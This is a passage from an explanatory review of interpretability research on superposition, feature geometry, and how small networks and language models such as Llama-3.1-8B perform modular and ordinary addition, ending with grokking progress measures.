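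Liu and colleagues compared the toy model with four families of real language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, which ranged from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the language-model head, the final matrix that turns activations into a score for every possible next token. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. They then fitted the models' prediction error as the sum of a term proportional to 1/m^a and a constant for the error that does not depend on model size. The toy model predicts a = 1, and the fit gave 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, implied 0.88 ± 0.06.

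This is good evidence that language models overlap their token directions, though it is not very surprising, because more than 50,000 tokens cannot each have their own dimension in a space of a few thousand. The more informative result is that the models represent rare tokens at all instead of dropping them. The 1/m pattern is weak evidence of how the directions are arranged, because random directions would produce it too.

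The match in the error is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Wider models in these families are also deeper, and Liu and colleagues have to assume that the error due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues note that the overlap measurements cover only the head, not the layers before it. Training conditions also differ, since language models reach strong superposition with ordinary weight decay, while the toy model needed the opposite. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be because language models are trained with a different measure of error, but they did not test this.

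### Correlated features and the circle of months

Researchers have found feature directions in language models arranged in ways that the polytopes do not explain. Features with related meanings form clusters, whereas features in the standard toy model are arranged to interfere with each other as little as possible. The months lie on a circle in calendar order. Twelve independent features could also form a regular polygon, but their order around it would be arbitrary.

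In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) traced both arrangements to correlations in the data. They kept the ReLU output model, a kind of autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it), but replaced the artificial features with words. The words were the 10,000 most frequent in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Each training example recorded which of these words occurred in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This gave about 1.6 million examples with realistic correlations and known features.

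Before the ReLU, the network's reading for word i is

|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ

where fᵢ is 1 if the word is present, wᵢ is its direction, bᵢ is the bias and the sum runs over all the other words. The first term is the word's own signal and the sum is interference. With independent features the interference is noise. But "Christmas" often occurs in the same passages as "December", so if their directions overlap, the presence of "December" raises the reading for "Christmas" when "Christmas" is more likely to be there. The interference has become useful.

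In an extreme case, the network hardly reconstructed the word "Beatles" when the input contained nothing else. It reconstructed the word fairly well in real passages, and the other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". The ReLU and a negative bias still served to keep the network from reconstructing "Beatles" in similar passages that do not mention the band.

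Weight decay favours this kind of solution because it needs much smaller weights. Suppose the network has d words and m dimensions. If it treats interference as noise, each word it represents needs a direction of length about 1 to produce a full reading by itself, so representing all of them gives

Σᵢ |wᵢ|² ≈ d

Now suppose that the words are so strongly correlated that all the variation in the data fits into m dimensions. The network can then reconstruct the data by projecting it onto those dimensions. The matrix WᵀW that does this has m eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The sum of its eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal entries, which are the squared lengths of the word directions, so

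Σᵢ |wᵢ|² = m

With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the second solution has a tenth of the squared weight. On average, only a tenth of the reading for a word that is present comes from the word itself, and the rest comes from correlated words. Real text fits into fewer dimensions only approximately, so the network still has to filter out some interference. Prieto and colleagues do not fully explain when a network learns each solution.

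Their experiments fit the argument. With 200 dimensions, the words formed clear clusters such as verbs, names and sports. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but adding weight decay brought them back. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, and a decoder without a ReLU could recover them almost perfectly. Most words could not be recovered this well without a ReLU. In one network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words could be recovered without one by a looser standard, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder.

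Liu and colleagues found instead that weight decay reduces superposition, but the features in their data were independent. No feature could help to reconstruct another, so the model could shrink its weights only by representing fewer features. Correlated features can help to reconstruct one another, which gives the model a better way to keep its weights small. Language models train on correlated features, so the result for correlated features is probably the better guide to them.

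The circle follows from the statistics of text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. They prove that this symmetry produces the circle in word-embedding models, simple models that assign each word a direction. In outline, when correlations depend only on distance around a cycle, the broadest patterns of variation are a sine wave and a cosine wave around the year, and these give the coordinates of a point on a circle. Their predictions also matched the geometry of large language models.

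Karkada and colleagues then removed every sentence in which two months occurred together, and the circle remained. They explain this by a hidden variable, such as the time of year, that affects many words at once, so words like "snow" and "harvest" still carry information about which months are close together. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the explanation to other symmetries, including one that places stars and other celestial objects on a sphere, but only suggests that it holds for the activations of language models.

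The same data can also produce either geometry, depending on the number of dimensions. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on twelve artificial features whose correlations ran in a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, as in the original toy model, and with twelve, each had its own dimension. A language model could therefore have a circle of months without arranging all its features by correlation, especially since the pressure to share dimensions may differ between common and rare features.

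Features can also form a circle for reasons unrelated to correlation. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, showing it each pair only once. The network developed directions for latitude and longitude, which the researchers could use to locate cities they had left out when finding those directions. The map appeared because the task required coordinates, not because some cities occurred together more often. Circles in networks that do modular addition also arise from what the task requires, so finding a circle in a language model does not by itself show why it is there.

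### Weights that connect features by accident

When features overlap, so do the connections between them. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) illustrates this with the same toy model. The matrix WᵀW contains the effective weight from every feature to every other. Ideally each feature would connect only to itself, but when five features form a pentagon, each also connects to the other four. The paper calls these extra connections interference weights. They affect the output, but the network would do at least as well without them.

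Olah and colleagues trained the toy model twice from different random starting points to tell the two kinds of weight apart. The useful weights agreed between the two networks, while the interference weights were unrelated. They had earlier seen a similar pattern in a small one-layer language model, in the weights from its features to its output tokens. This is modest evidence for transfer, and they describe their note as very preliminary.

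In the language model, however, some useful weights were no larger than the interference weights, so discarding all the small ones would also remove part of the real mechanism. Olah and colleagues reproduced this problem in a second toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Deleting each weight to see whether the error rises is a more reliable test, but the number of weights grows as the square of the number of features, so ten million features have a hundred trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues think this may be the main obstacle to describing a model's circuits as a whole instead of one example at a time.

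### Storing features and computing with them

The networks described so far only store features and read them back. A language model also has to combine them, for example to recognize that a passage is both in French and about law. Computing in superposition means calculating more of these combinations than the layer has neurons, which is considerably harder than storing features.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) bounds how much harder it is to compute with features in superposition than to store them. If only a few features are active at a time, the number that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width m. With a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, the number of logical ANDs that it can compute grows only as about m²/log m. This limit applies to designs that must work for any choice of which inputs to combine,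 so a network specialized for one set of combinations might do better. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the limit and makes no errors.

Shi and colleagues describe another construction, by Kaarel Hänni and colleagues, in which several neurons together detect whether a given pair of inputs is on. Each neuron receives a random selection of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it becomes active only when at least two of its inputs are on. The average activation of all the neurons connected to both inputs in a pair indicates whether both are on. Other pairs sometimes activate the same neurons, but this has little effect on the average if few inputs are on at once.

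It is less clear that training finds anything similar. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Computing each absolute value separately takes two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, so 40 neurons are enough for 20 features. With sparse inputs, the trained network shared neurons between features and approximated the absolute values of more than 20. In places, one feature interfered strongly with another but received hardly any interference back, and the network used an additional neuron to cancel the strong interference.

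A later and more demanding example led to a dispute. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Its error was lower than if it had computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the other 50, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network had a connection that carried the inputs past the neurons, and random overlaps in how it encoded the inputs leaked small amounts of each one into the others' outputs. In effect its target was

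y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes the inputs together. The network was gaining by fitting the Mx term. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. When they took a network trained with the mixing term and continued training it without the term, its error immediately went back to that of the simple solution. This rules out the possibility that the mixing had only helped training to find a better solution.

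Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, kept the clean target but changed how training scores errors. Training on squared error again produced a network that computed half the functions and ignored the rest, while training on the fourth power of the error produced one that computed all 100 about equally well. The fourth power gives much more weight to large errors. One error of 1 and sixteen errors of ¼ have the same total squared error, but under the fourth power the single error counts sixteen times as much as the other sixteen combined. Heimersheim coauthored all three papers, so the researchers are partly correcting their own work.

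The new network gave each input its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs. When the researchers moved the activity from one input's neurons to another's, the network's strongest output always switched to the second input. On the fourth-power measure, the simple solution's error was about 28 times the new network's. The new network's outputs were consistently too small, which limits the interference that active inputs cause elsewhere. Still, this is convincing evidence that training can produce computation in superposition. The solution also resembles the random combinations in the construction by Hänni and colleagues.

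It is unclear whether the same happens in language models. The toy result depended on whether the error was raised to the second or fourth power, whereas language models are trained on the logarithm of the probability they give to the correct token. The theoretical guarantees are also far from covering networks of practical size. One version of the Hänni construction needs a width proportional to the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs, which for a million inputs is about 25 billion before the constant factor. Finding computed features in a language model would not settle the question either, because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the AND of every pair of inputs can be read off the neurons of a suitable random, untrained network.

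A more direct test uses the theory's prediction that a network computing in superposition must keep removing interference to prevent errors from accumulating from layer to layer. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the activations of language models and measured the effect. If a model removes small errors from each feature separately, a change concentrated on one feature should have more effect than an equally large change spread over many. They found this for directions likely to be features, including some from sparse autoencoders, but not for random directions. The result is consistent with computation in superposition, but it does not identify anything the models compute that way.

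### Overlap transfers better than the shapes

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks, but thought it "much more uncertain" whether its geometry would. Later work supports both judgements. Language models have overlapping token directions, and at least one small language model has what look like interference weights, but the regular polytopes remain a result about toy models. The shapes researchers find in language models, such as clusters and ordered circles, reflect which words occur together or what a task requires. A language model's width is enough to reasonably estimate the average overlap between its token directions, but predicting which features interfere also requires knowledge of its training text.

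## Addition by rotation, in small networks and in language models

Modular addition is the best-understood task for which a network arranges its inputs in a circle. Nanda and colleagues worked out how their one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113, and other researchers have since looked for the same method in language models. Addition is well suited to this work because the answers are easy to check and researchers can distinguish between possible methods by examining the network's internals.

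### The algorithm in a one-layer transformer

On a clock face, adding hours means turning the hand further round. The small network adds in a similar way on a circle with p positions, where p is the modulus. It represents a number a by the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle, and with k = 14, each number is 14 positions further round than the one before. The network stores the sine and cosine of the angle, a pair known as a Fourier feature.

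The algorithm has four steps. First, the embedding, which turns each input symbol into activations, supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb. The attention heads and neurons then combine them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Next, the output weights give every possible answer c a score:

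cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of p. The network then adds the scores from several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1. One position is 360/7, or 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. Their sum is 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, or two positions. The network gets there without handling angles directly. The cosine of the sum is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 and the sine is (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97, which are the coordinates of the number 2. The seven possible answers then score as follows:

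| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The correct answer, 2, scores well above the others. With p = 113 and k = 1, however, the answers on either side of the correct one score 0.9985, so a tiny error could change which answer scores highest. Choosing another frequency does not help because 113 is prime, so a different k only rearranges the numbers around the circle and still places two wrong answers next to the right one.

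But the wrong answers that score almost as high as the correct one differ between frequencies. At k = 14, they are the answers 8 away from the correct one, because 8 × 14 is 112, one short of a full turn. Those same answers score −0.99 at k = 35, so their total over the two frequencies is close to 0, compared with 2 for the correct answer. Answers 16 away score 0.99 and 0.96 at these two frequencies, but −0.65 at k = 52. The network in Nanda and colleagues' main experiment used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, a margin of about 2.4, compared with 0.0015 with a single frequency.

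Several interventions support this account. When Nanda and colleagues kept only these five frequencies in the network's outputs, its error fell by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. When they instead removed the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of these frequencies, the network did worse than random guessing. Replacing 433 of its 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using a single frequency, raised the error by only 3%. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, each used the same algorithm with its own three or four frequencies.

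The second step is the hard one for a network because it multiplies one input by another, and neurons mostly add. An attention head can multiply because it copies information in proportion to how strongly it attends, so its output is a product of two quantities that can both depend on the inputs. Two of the four heads in the network multiplied this way.

Networks without attention need another way to multiply. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed one in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. Their network adds the embeddings of the two numbers x and y and passes the result through a layer of ReLU neurons. Squaring a sum produces a product, since (u + v)² = u² + 2uv + v², and the ReLU is enough like a square to produce one too. When they replaced the ReLU after training with a square or an absolute value, the network still answered every sum correctly. With the identity function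 or a cube, which lack the required symmetry, accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly chance for their modulus of 23.

Squaring u + v produces the term 2uv, which supports the answer x + y, but also u² and v², which support x + x and y + y, each half as strongly. He et al. proved that an idealized version of the network has these false peaks. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, they would be at 3 and 1. Each neuron also adds its own noise, so no single neuron reliably indicates the answer, even in a network that follows an exact mathematical rule. The noise cancels only when many neurons with different phases contribute, which the paper calls majority voting.

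### The Pizza algorithm

Small changes to the network can produce a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the method described by Nanda and colleagues the Clock. They trained similar transformers on addition modulo 59 and found that some used a different method, which they called the Pizza.

The Pizza also starts with numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two inputs instead of adding their angles. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the midpoint lies at 231.4 degrees, 0.90 of the way from the centre to the circle. Doubling that angle gives 462.9 degrees, which again points to 2. The sums 6 + 3 and 2 + 0 also equal 2 modulo 7, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, at distances of 0.22 and 0.62, with the second on the opposite side of the centre. Because the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line,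 the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this using absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily.

The two algorithms score an answer c differently:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The additional factor in the Pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line and so can't be used to determine the sum. The correct answer's score therefore depends on the difference between the inputs in the Pizza but not in the Clock, which makes it possible to tell the two apart. Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in a network whose attention they had fixed at a constant value. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. That network got 33% of sums right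 with one circle and 91% with three, because each circle fails on different pairs.

Whether a network learns the Pizza or the Clock depends on how much it can rely on attention. Zhong and colleagues varied attention between constant and normal, and the networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as attention got stronger. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. This fits the explanation that the Clock needs multiplication, which attention provides.

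Many of the networks used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, had circular embeddings. The criterion for a circle was strict, so some of the others may have been partly circular. But Zhong and colleagues also found numbers arranged along lines and complicated three-dimensional curves, which they did not explain.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that such differences matter less than they seem to, and that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The original theorem recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and together the frequencies leave only one. This fairly describes what the two algorithms have in common, but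 a researcher would also need to know how they differ to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong. Researchers looking for "the toy algorithm" in a language model therefore need to specify which steps they are looking for.

### Numbers on a helix

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so a single circle cannot represent it. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that language models combine several circles with a straight line. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 81%, 77% and 98% correctly, respectively.

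"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" describes the activations for a number a as a combination of nine quantities: a itself, and the sine and cosine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle forms a helix, like a spiral staircase, and the paper also calls the version with four circles a helix. The period of 2 distinguishes odd from even numbers, the period of 10 gives the last digit, and the line and the period of 100 give the approximate size. These periods fit the decimal system, whereas the small network's frequencies differed between training runs.

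To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave them a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the activations for that number with a helix-based reconstruction of those for the right one, and measured how much this raised the score of the right answer. The table shows the best result over all layers for GPT-J, their main model. The second column shows the effect of inserting the complete original activations. The last two columns show the effects of alternative reconstructions with the same number of dimensions, one using the directions in which the activations vary most (the principal components) and the other using powers of a.

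| Task | Complete activations | Helix | Principal components | Powers of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the complete activations, more than the principal components do, even though they capture more of the overall variation. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so having nine adjustable parameters does not by itself explain the result. Removing the helix from the activations hurt addition about as much as removing the activations entirely. The results in the bottom three rows are weaker. The principal components do clearly better in multiplication and division,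 so the activations must contain other information about numbers that these tasks use. The helix recovers only two thirds of the effect for x − a = 0, even though solving it only requires repeating a.

Kantamneni and Tegmark go further and conclude that all three models add by the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, they found that a few attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last position in the text, where the answer has to appear. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into the answer. The helix for a + b reproduced the activations at the last position very well, in some layers better than 27 principal components.

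This is good evidence that the models compute the sum as an intermediate quantity in periodic form, but much weaker evidence for the Clock. The Pizza also produces periodic scores for a + b, and so could a large table of stored sums encoded in the same way. The Clock is a particular way of getting from the two inputs to the sum, and the quality of the final helix doesn't show how the models do that.

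### Periodic codes that a model cannot use

Much of the evidence for periodic codes comes from Fourier spectra, which show how strongly a set of embeddings repeats at each period. A spike at period 10, for example, means that a pattern recurs every ten numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including transformers, other kinds of language model, and simple word embeddings that predate large models. They found the same spikes in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. Such a count cannot do arithmetic, so the spikes alone don't show that a system can.

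Fu and colleagues then trained several networks with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text. They tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. The transformer scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, scored about 0, although its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

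They also proved that this can happen. A spike at period 10 means that the average embedding differs between numbers with different last digits, but the groups can still overlap. Suppose the embedding of each two-digit number is the sum of its digits. The averages for different last digits are then different, so the spectrum has a spike. But 19, 28, 37 and 46 all have the embedding 10, so their last digits can't be recovered from it. The LSTM had a similar problem, because its embeddings of numbers with the same last digit varied so much that they obscured the differences between the groups.

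Replacing every number in the training text with one drawn at random from the same frequency distribution left the spikes intact but reduced the transformer's score to chance. Swapping numbers between texts, which keeps sequences of numbers but separates them from their surrounding words, lowered the score from 85 to 29. Limiting each training sequence to a single number gave a score of 45. The transformer therefore seems to learn a usable code from both the words around a number and the other numbers nearby.

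Fu and colleagues criticize studies that inferred modular structure from spectra, and they include the work on modular addition. The criticism is weak for that work, because Nanda and colleagues also removed the frequencies and measured how much worse the model performed. It is more serious for claims about language models that rely on the spectrum alone. Still, usable encodings of remainders are common in language models. Classifiers could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

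Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition, and whether these developed the periodic code depended on how the numbers were split into tokens. When numbers of up to nine digits are split into three-digit tokens, each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, apart from the carry. These networks reliably learned clean codes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. When sums are below 1,000, each number fits into one token and no sum has to wrap around. Networks trained on these sums developed different representations depending on the random seed and the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights), and the classifiers stayed near chance. Training a network only to add therefore doesn't always produce the periodic code. The code develops when the task requires modular sums, as it did by design for nearly every small network in the original experiments, or because of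 regularities in ordinary text.

### A collection of rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) give a very different account of the same kind of arithmetic in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and concluded that these models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, rather than a general algorithm or memorized answers.

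They first looked for the parts of each model that matter for arithmetic by replacing the activations of one component at a time with those from a different problem. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the neurons in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance. About 45% of the important neurons for each operator were not important for any other operator.

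They then recorded when each important neuron was active. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds to any subtraction with a result between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number falls in a certain range or when both numbers are odd. Each rule raises the scores of many wrong answers as well as the right one, 158, but only 158 gets a higher score from all of them. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the most important neurons to a rule of this kind. They counted a match when at least 60% of the relevant problems overlapped, which means many of the rules are only approximate descriptions.

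Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar account of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, describing two parallel paths for sums such as 36 + 59. One path estimates the size of the result. The other works out the last digit with features that act like entries in an addition table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Together they give 95, the only number of about the right size that ends in 5.

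Their method replaces the model's neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, but it takes the attention patterns as given. In the network Nanda and colleagues studied, attention did some of the multiplying, so this method could miss a similar step in a language model. The researchers say the method gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They present their examples as proof that a mechanism exists, without claiming that it is typical.

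These accounts conflict less with the helix than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 4 follows a rule of thumb, but it is also part of a code with a period of 10. An algorithm can also build its answer from many unreliable contributions, as He and colleagues found in a network that does exact modular addition. The main disagreement is over whether the neurons form one general mechanism or a set of separate rules. A general mechanism should produce a common code for the sum, which later layers can use whatever the question was about. If the rules are separate, there is no particular reason to expect the neurons for one kind of question to work for another.

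### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on plain sums and on questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?" The model represents the months as a circle, and answering the month questions requires addition modulo 12, so they are the natural place for a language model to use the toy algorithm.

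The model could find the month six months after August in two obvious ways. It could start at August and move six places around a circle of twelve months to reach February. Or it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February. Only the second method produces the number 14, which stays distinct from 2 until the last step. That method therefore needs an extra operation when the count passes December.

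The model's mistakes are evidence for the second method. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of them when the sum was larger. It did even worse when Feucht and colleagues explicitly asked for sums modulo 7, 12 or 24.

To find where the calculation happens, they searched each layer for a small set of directions, at most 16, that carried one quantity, such as the starting month. They tested each set by copying its values from one question into another. Copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", for example, should make the model answer December. Just before the neurons of layer 18, they could change the starting month and the number of months separately. Just after those neurons, they could change the answer but mostly could not change the two inputs separately. The same shift happened at layer 18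 for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

In their decisive experiments, Feucht and colleagues copied activations between different tasks. When they copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. At layer 18, it gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time across months, weekdays and hours, and for months it did about as well as on ordinary questions.

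Activations were also copied in the other direction, from month questions into plain sums. With activations from "six months after August", the model answered 14, which is 8 (for August) plus 6. It gave the predicted number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, and never answered with a month. Questions whose answer was March produced 3 or 15, depending on whether the month and the offset added up to 3 or 15, so the model had not yet reduced the total to a month. The answers that were 100 too large are consistent with a periodic code, because 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle whose period divides 100.

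When the model answered a month question incorrectly, copying its activations into a plain sum produced the correct total in 63% of cases. For "twenty months after October", that total is 30. The model often adds correctly and then fails to convert the total into a month. A model that rotated around a circle of twelve would not have this weakness.

Feucht and colleagues also could not reliably find the circle of months where the model would have needed it. They found it throughout the model at the position of the word for the month, but at the last position, where the calculation takes place, they could not reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18. At layer 18 they found circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. They located these circles using only plain sums, then used them to change the answers to the other questions. For "four months after March", moving the total from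 7 to 6 on all the relevant circles should change July to June, and such changes generally worked. But the researchers had to make the new values ten times as large as the natural ones, which suggests that other parts of the model also carry the sum.

Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18, account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. Removing them cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons left it at 86%. The 28 include all the neurons used for months and weekdays, and all but one of those used for hours. The 28 fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the neurons in each group together produce a point at the correct angle for the sum. Two of them track whether the total is odd or even, and removing just these two shifted the model's predictions towards neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

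This sharing is hard to explain if every kind of question has its own set of rules. It shows that the 28 neurons' combined output encodes the sum in a form that works across tasks, at least in this layer. This is consistent with Nikankin and colleagues' description of individual neurons, since the 28 also respond to simple patterns.

The results for weekdays are less clear. Removing the shared neurons also hurt performance on weekday questions, but the model seems to number the days unusually, with an apparent shift of four in one experiment, while another experiment worked best with Saturday as zero. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand this numbering. They did not study how the model turns 14 into February, and they caution that other models may work differently.

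### How far the representation and the algorithm transfer

The periodic representation transfers from small networks to language models in its general form, but not in its details. Several language models encode numbers with sines and cosines, and changing these values changes the models' answers to sums, which is stronger evidence that the models use this code than a Fourier spectrum alone. The periods in language models follow the decimal system, a linear component helps represent size, and some tasks use information outside the helix that the periodic and linear components form. The cause may also differ, because the small network needs a circle to solve its only task, whereas a language model can learn one from the contexts in which numbers appear in text.

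No one has shown that the complete algorithm transfers. For questions about months, the most literal version of the claim is wrong, at least in Llama-3.1-8B, which represents the twelve months in a circle but does not use that circle to add. Inferring a computation from the shape of a representation is therefore risky, since someone who knew the work on modular addition and had found only the circle would have had good reason to guess the wrong algorithm.

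Modular addition may still be one component of ordinary addition in language models, with periods that come from decimal notation instead of the calendar. To find the position of 18 + 4 on a circle with a period of 10, Llama-3.1-8B has to add modulo 10, which is the same kind of problem that the small networks solve. Like those networks, it also combines several periods to single out one answer.

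It is uncertain whether that component works like the Clock, the Pizza or a table of stored cases. Llama's neurons can multiply, because each one's output is the product of two separate readings of its input. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from the starting point and the other from the amount to add, much as the Clock's identities require. But for plain sums, all 28 mix the two numbers in both readings. A useful next test would be to isolate a single circle and see whether the model's confidence depends on the difference between the two numbers, since this test distinguished the algorithms in small networks.

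## Competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits during training

Grokking in a network that learns to add by rotation is usually explained as a competition between two circuits. A memorizing circuit forms quickly and stores the training answers. A generalizing circuit carries out the rule but grows more slowly, and at first it has no visible effect on unseen sums. Weight decay then removes the stored answers, and the network starts to get unseen sums right.

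If pretraining worked the same way, a language model could have a nearly complete ability that did not yet show in its answers. There is evidence that skills can appear abruptly in language models and that internal structure sometimes forms before the skill that depends on it. There is much less evidence that general circuits replace memorized answers during ordinary pretraining.

### Two progress measures and three phases

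Accuracy on unseen sums is a poor measure of a circuit that is still too weak to determine the network's answers. Nanda and colleagues therefore defined two progress measures, using the five frequencies they had found in the fully trained modular-addition network. To compute either measure, they first wrote the network's outputs as a sum of waves that repeat as the two inputs change.

The researchers calculate the restricted loss by keeping only a constant and the waves that the rotation algorithm needs, then measuring the error of what remains. A low restricted loss means that the network could answer by rotation alone. They calculate the excluded loss by removing the five frequencies and measuring the error on the training sums. Stored answers need not be periodic, so they should be spread over all the frequencies and survive the removal. The excluded loss therefore rises only when the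 network starts to depend on rotation.

| Phase | Passes through the data | Error on training sums | Error on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

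The ordinary error curves stay almost flat for 8,000 passes, but the excluded loss shows that the network is changing how it gets the training answers. The network suddenly improves on unseen sums only during cleanup, after the generalizing circuit has formed.

The sum of the squared weights falls gradually during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drives both. A run without weight decay did not grok, and its excluded loss never rose, so the circuit apparently did not form. But dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also produced grokking when it switched off 20% or 50% of them, while a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never did. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the rotation algorithm has to be spread across many neurons, which weight decay and dropout encourage and the absolute penalty discourages.

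The main weakness of these measures is that researchers can calculate them only after working out the finished algorithm and its frequencies for that run. In all five runs, memorization was complete after about 1,400 passes, but the later phases came at different times, which researchers could not predict from the measures.

### Why memorizing becomes more expensive

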